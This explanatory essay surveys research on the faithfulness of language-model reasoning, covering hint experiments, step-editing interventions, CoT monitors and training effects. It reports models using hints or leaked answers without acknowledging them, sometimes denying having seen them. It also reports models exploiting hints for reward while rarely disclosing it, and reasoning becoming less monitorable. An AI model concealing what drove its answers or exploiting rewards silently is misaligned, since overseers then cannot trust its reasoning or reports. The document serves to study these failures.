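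Stability is an even looser match, because a PDP network updates the same units until they settle, whereas a language model's activity passes through each layer once for each word it processes. Macar and colleagues measured how strongly a concept's pattern pushes the model towards the concept's own name, which is closer to ease of expression than to stability. Concepts that scored high on this measure tended to lie further along the direction that separated detected concepts from missed ones (a correlation of 0.61). This correlation doesn't show that being easy to express made the concepts easier to detect.

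Unlike most PDP models, language models also store some of the activity they computed for each earlier word and use it when processing later ones. In an experiment that Macar and colleagues describe, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) injected a concept only during the first part of a conversation and asked about it in the second. Their model detected the concept on 0.3% of trials by default, but on 39.9% when the prompt included an accurate explanation of how such introspection might work.

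Lindsey tested whether a model uses this record to decide what it meant to say. He inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and asked whether the model had intended it. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident, whereas people in the choice-blindness experiments often defended a face they had rejected. The model was more likely to accept the word as its own when Lindsey injected the pattern for bread into its activity before the inserted word. That report was grounded to the extent that it depended on the model's earlier internal state, but it was false because Lindsey had put both the thought and the word there.

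## Written reasoning as an account of how a model reached its answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95 before it said that it had carried the 1, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. Models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. Each word a model writes becomes input for the words that follow, so a carried 1 in the written reasoning could be used to calculate the answer.

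A model could ignore its written reasoning when it produces an answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues argue in *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) that researchers too often assume this reasoning, called chain of thought (CoT), explains the model. About a quarter of the papers they examined treated it as a way to make models interpretable, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

### When a sum has to be written down

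A language model can probably answer 7 + 8 × 2 without writing anything first. Its layers work in order, so an earlier layer could compute 16 and a later one 23. Suppose the model must then multiply by 17, subtract 46 and divide by 5, which gives 391, then 345, then 69. If the model reaches 391 only in its last few layers, it has no layers left for the remaining steps.

Writing "391" solves this problem because the number re-enters the network at the first layer. It then works much like a running total in ACT*'s working memory, which production rules can use wherever it came from. As with working memory, the text doesn't show how a result was computed. The model might subtract 46 by two parallel paths, as Haiku did when it added 36 and 59, but it would still write "345".

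How much a model can do without writing depends on its network. For example, a hypothetical 36-layer network that needs ten layers for each step could do three steps in a row but not four. Designers can raise this limit with looped Transformers, which send activity through the same layers more than once. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses them. The safety experts it quoted worried mainly that other companies would take the technique so far that nobody could follow a model's reasoning steps.

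Ericsson and Simon argue that people who think aloud put into words what they already have in mind, and would usually reach the same answer in silence. The comparison with thinking aloud therefore doesn't hold for a model that needs its text to reach its answer. The text is part of the model's method, like the digits someone writes when doing long multiplication on paper.

The wording of reasoning texts can also mislead. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) observes that they sound like something a tutor might say, although models use language very differently from people.

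### Hints that models used without mentioning

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influences their answers. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that they added biasing features to prompts, such as example questions whose correct answers followed a positional pattern. The features changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson had found that the position of the stockings influenced people's choices, though people didn't mention it when explaining them.

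The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this result means the question can't affect the answer only through the text. If it did, similar texts should lead to similar answers. In Turpin's experiments the answers differed with the bias, so some of the bias's influence must have bypassed the text.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested newer models that had extra training to reason at length before answering. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't seem to explain the omissions. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) mentions some cases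 in which models wrote that they saw no hint.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models and 498 questions. He asked each question with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and counted the hint as influential if the model switched to that answer. Two classifiers judged whether the reasoning text acknowledged the hint. One was Claude Sonnet 4. The other searched for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to a panel of three models.

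| Hint | Answers that switched | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists it | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained it from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

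The classifiers probably disagree about the professor because a text can mention the professor's opinion without presenting it as the reason for the answer. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, acknowledgement rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young suggests the difference arose because his hints were more explicit, his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, or the model itself had changed.

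The hint may not have caused some of the switches that the models didn't attribute to it. Young's sixth hint just moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, and only 186 answers switched. Almost any change to a prompt can change an undecided model's answer, so perhaps none of these switches had much to do with the hint. If 186 of the 650 switches in the first row also had little to do with the hint, the models were right not to mention it in those cases, and the acknowledgement rate for the rest would be about 50% instead of 35.5%.

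Young also searched for hint-related words in the final replies that the models write after reasoning. Such words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the replies. Young suggests that models suppress acknowledgement of the hint. A simpler explanation is that replies are short and rarely describe how the model reached the answer. Someone who reads only the reply will usually miss the references to hints in the reasoning text.

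Models can also give misleading reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) describes models that give the same answer to logically contradictory questions and support it with different reasoning each time. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether it is shorter. Each explanation could look convincing on its own, but they can't both reflect a consistent view of which river is longer.

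### Real arguments with a missing source

Suppose a prompt includes a hint that a professor favours answer B, and the model writes three arguments for B without mentioning the professor. The hint may have led directly to the answer, in which case the arguments had no effect on it. Or the hint may have led the model to write the arguments, which then led it to choose B. In the second case the text is incomplete, but its arguments did contribute to the answer. The same could be true of the shopper's explanation that her stockings felt softest.

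Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, separated these routes by combining prompts and texts that didn't belong together. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer when the model receives prompt $x$ and reasoning text $c$, and let the subscript $h$ mark the versions with a hint. Then, averaged over many questions,

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

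In an invented example, the model gives B a probability of 0.10 when neither the prompt nor the text comes from the hinted version. If adding the hint to the prompt alone raises this to 0.30, the direct effect is 0.20. If substituting only the text written after the hint raises it from 0.10 to 0.35, the indirect effect is 0.25.

Zaman and Srivastava found that the professor's hint had an indirect effect on the hinted answer for all three small models on all three sets of questions, although the texts didn't mention the hint. When the prompt's metadata listed the answer, the direct effect was generally larger, probably because the model could copy the answer.

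They also argue that many omissions come from compressing a complicated computation into a short text. If so, a model that writes several texts for the same question should sometimes mention the hint. With the professor's hint, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. This sounds better than it is. If each attempt has the same probability $q$ of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention is

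$$1 - (1-q)^{16}$$

which is 89% when $q$ is only 13%. Someone who reads a single text would usually not learn about the professor. The other two models stayed below 50%, and for the other kinds of hint, extra attempts made little difference to any of the three.

### Clues that are too hard to use silently

A model that sees the answer in a prompt does not need to write about it. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (METR, 2025) tested what happens when the model has to work the answer out from a clue. METR, which evaluates AI models, created 131 clues, some simple and others requiring the model to do a calculation or solve a brainteaser. It paired them with mathematics questions that the model had got wrong in all ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue.

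METR asked the models to solve the clues without writing out their reasoning, to find out which clues required writing. It then examined 21,272 reasoning texts involving clues the models couldn't solve that way. Only three texts plausibly neither showed the model's steps nor mentioned the clue, and METR was not sure about those three.

METR would also accept a text that shows the steps but gives a false source for them. In its example, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model claims to have dreamed that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The steps are right, but a reader would not learn that the calculation came from the prompt. METR's result is therefore good evidence that models write down steps they need, but weaker evidence that they disclose their sources.

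METR also had OpenAI's o3 model judge, without seeing the prompt, whether a text came from a model that had used a clue. It caught 99.3% of such texts and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. Its flags would be less useful if clue use were rare. If one text in 100 came from a model that had used a clue, only about a fifth of the flagged texts would be correctly flagged.

METR also used an unusual prompt that made its models use the clues reliably, and it warns that this may have made them mention the clues more often. But in a replication by Dhoot, 11 models from six families showed a similar contrast. They often followed simple hints without acknowledging them. When a hint required computation, they gave the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint about as often as would be expected with no hint.

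### Changing a written step

The most direct way to find out whether a model used a step is to change it. Suppose a researcher replaces 391 with 396 in the longer sum and lets the model continue. If the model writes 350 and answers 70, it used the number in the text. If it still answers 69, it may have computed the answer without using the text, or noticed the error and corrected it.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut models' written reasoning short or added mistakes to it to test how much the answers depended on it. The degree of dependence varied a great deal from task to task.

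In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) designed a task in which each change to a written reasoning step should produce one particular new answer. Suppose a prompt says that Mip's keeper is Dorv, Dorv's neighbour is Tazu and Lenk's neighbour is Quil. The model is asked for the neighbour of Mip's keeper, and it writes "Dorv" and then "Tazu". If a researcher changes "Dorv" to "Lenk", a model that relies on the written step should answer "Quil". Because the names are made up, the model can't have learned the answer in training.

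When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane replaced a name in Qwen3-4B's written reasoning with another name, the model gave the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. When they left the text unchanged and replaced the model's internal activity for the first name with its activity for the second, it gave the predicted answer 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they put the same activity in a random place. They conclude that editing the text overstates how much the model relies on its stated steps.

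The lower figure might instead understate this reliance. The researchers replaced the activity at layer 8, so earlier layers still carried activity from the original word, and later words could draw on it. Editing the text leaves no activity from the original word, so 88.2% seems the more relevant figure for someone who wants to know whether the answer depended on the written word.

A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, relied less on its stated steps. Replacing its internal activity produced the predicted answer 68.4% of the time on two-step problems but only 29.7% on six-step problems, while the larger model stayed between 75% and 79%. These results cover only problems that the models had originally solved in the right format, which the smaller model did less than half the time.

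Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured changes in confidence. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and compared the margin $m$ by which the model favoured the correct answer over its closest rival:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100$$

On arithmetic problems, a Llama model and a DeepSeek model lost more than 96% of their margin. On logic puzzles, Gemma 2 9B was 99% accurate, but its average loss was −52.5%, equivalent to a margin rising from 4 to 6.1. Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma's text merely rationalised an answer the model had already computed. Gemma evidently didn't need correct text to find the answer, but the text had some influence, since text with none would score zero. The margin could also have risen because the later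 steps were deleted, rather than because of the error.

A model may also use a step without depending on it. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that changing or removing a single step rarely mattered, because models could recover the answer from other steps. If a model writes 391 and later checks the multiplication, a researcher who deletes only the number or only the check may wrongly conclude that the model didn't use the number.

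### What training rewards

Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers. This encourages models to write text that helps them find the answer, whether or not the text reveals where the answer came from. Young reports that in Anthropic's 2025 study, such training made models acknowledge hints somewhat more often, but the improvement soon levelled off. When models learned in training to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

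Rewarding a model for what its reasoning says can make that reasoning an even less accurate account of how it reached its answer. If an automated grader penalises any mention of a leaked answer, the model can avoid the penalty by ignoring the leak or by using it silently, and the grader can't distinguish the two. If using the leak also earns more reward for correct answers, training will favour using it silently.

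Rewarding disclosure avoids this problem but may teach a model to mention hints whether or not it used them. Zaman and Srivastava doubt that training models to disclose such shortcuts carries over to new situations, because the tests so far have closely resembled the training.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its reasoning text revealed less about what it was doing. OpenAI aims to keep reasoning text away from automated graders during training.

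Developers don't always manage to keep a model's written reasoning separate from the reward function. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic found that a technical error had exposed about 8% of reasoning texts to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. This makes it harder to assume that training didn't affect the texts, though it doesn't show that the exposure changed them.

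### What a reader can check

A reader who has only the text of the longer sum can confirm that 391 minus 46 is 345 and that the numbers match the question. This tests whether the written reasoning is a sound argument, and it could be sound even if the model reached its answer some other way.

To find out what information the model used, the reader has to run it again with something changed. If changing 391 to 396 changes the answer to 70, the answer depended on that number. The same test shows what step came next, because a model that really subtracts 46 should now write 350, but it doesn't show how the model subtracts.

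Omissions are harder to find because the reader has to suspect something first. Someone who suspects that a professor's opinion mattered can remove it from the prompt and ask again several times, but the written reasoning doesn't show which other influences to test. It can still provide a clue when the task is too hard for the model to do without writing out the steps. If a model writes 23 and then 69 with nothing in between, and can't normally do the last three steps without writing, it probably got the 69 from somewhere else, perhaps the prompt.
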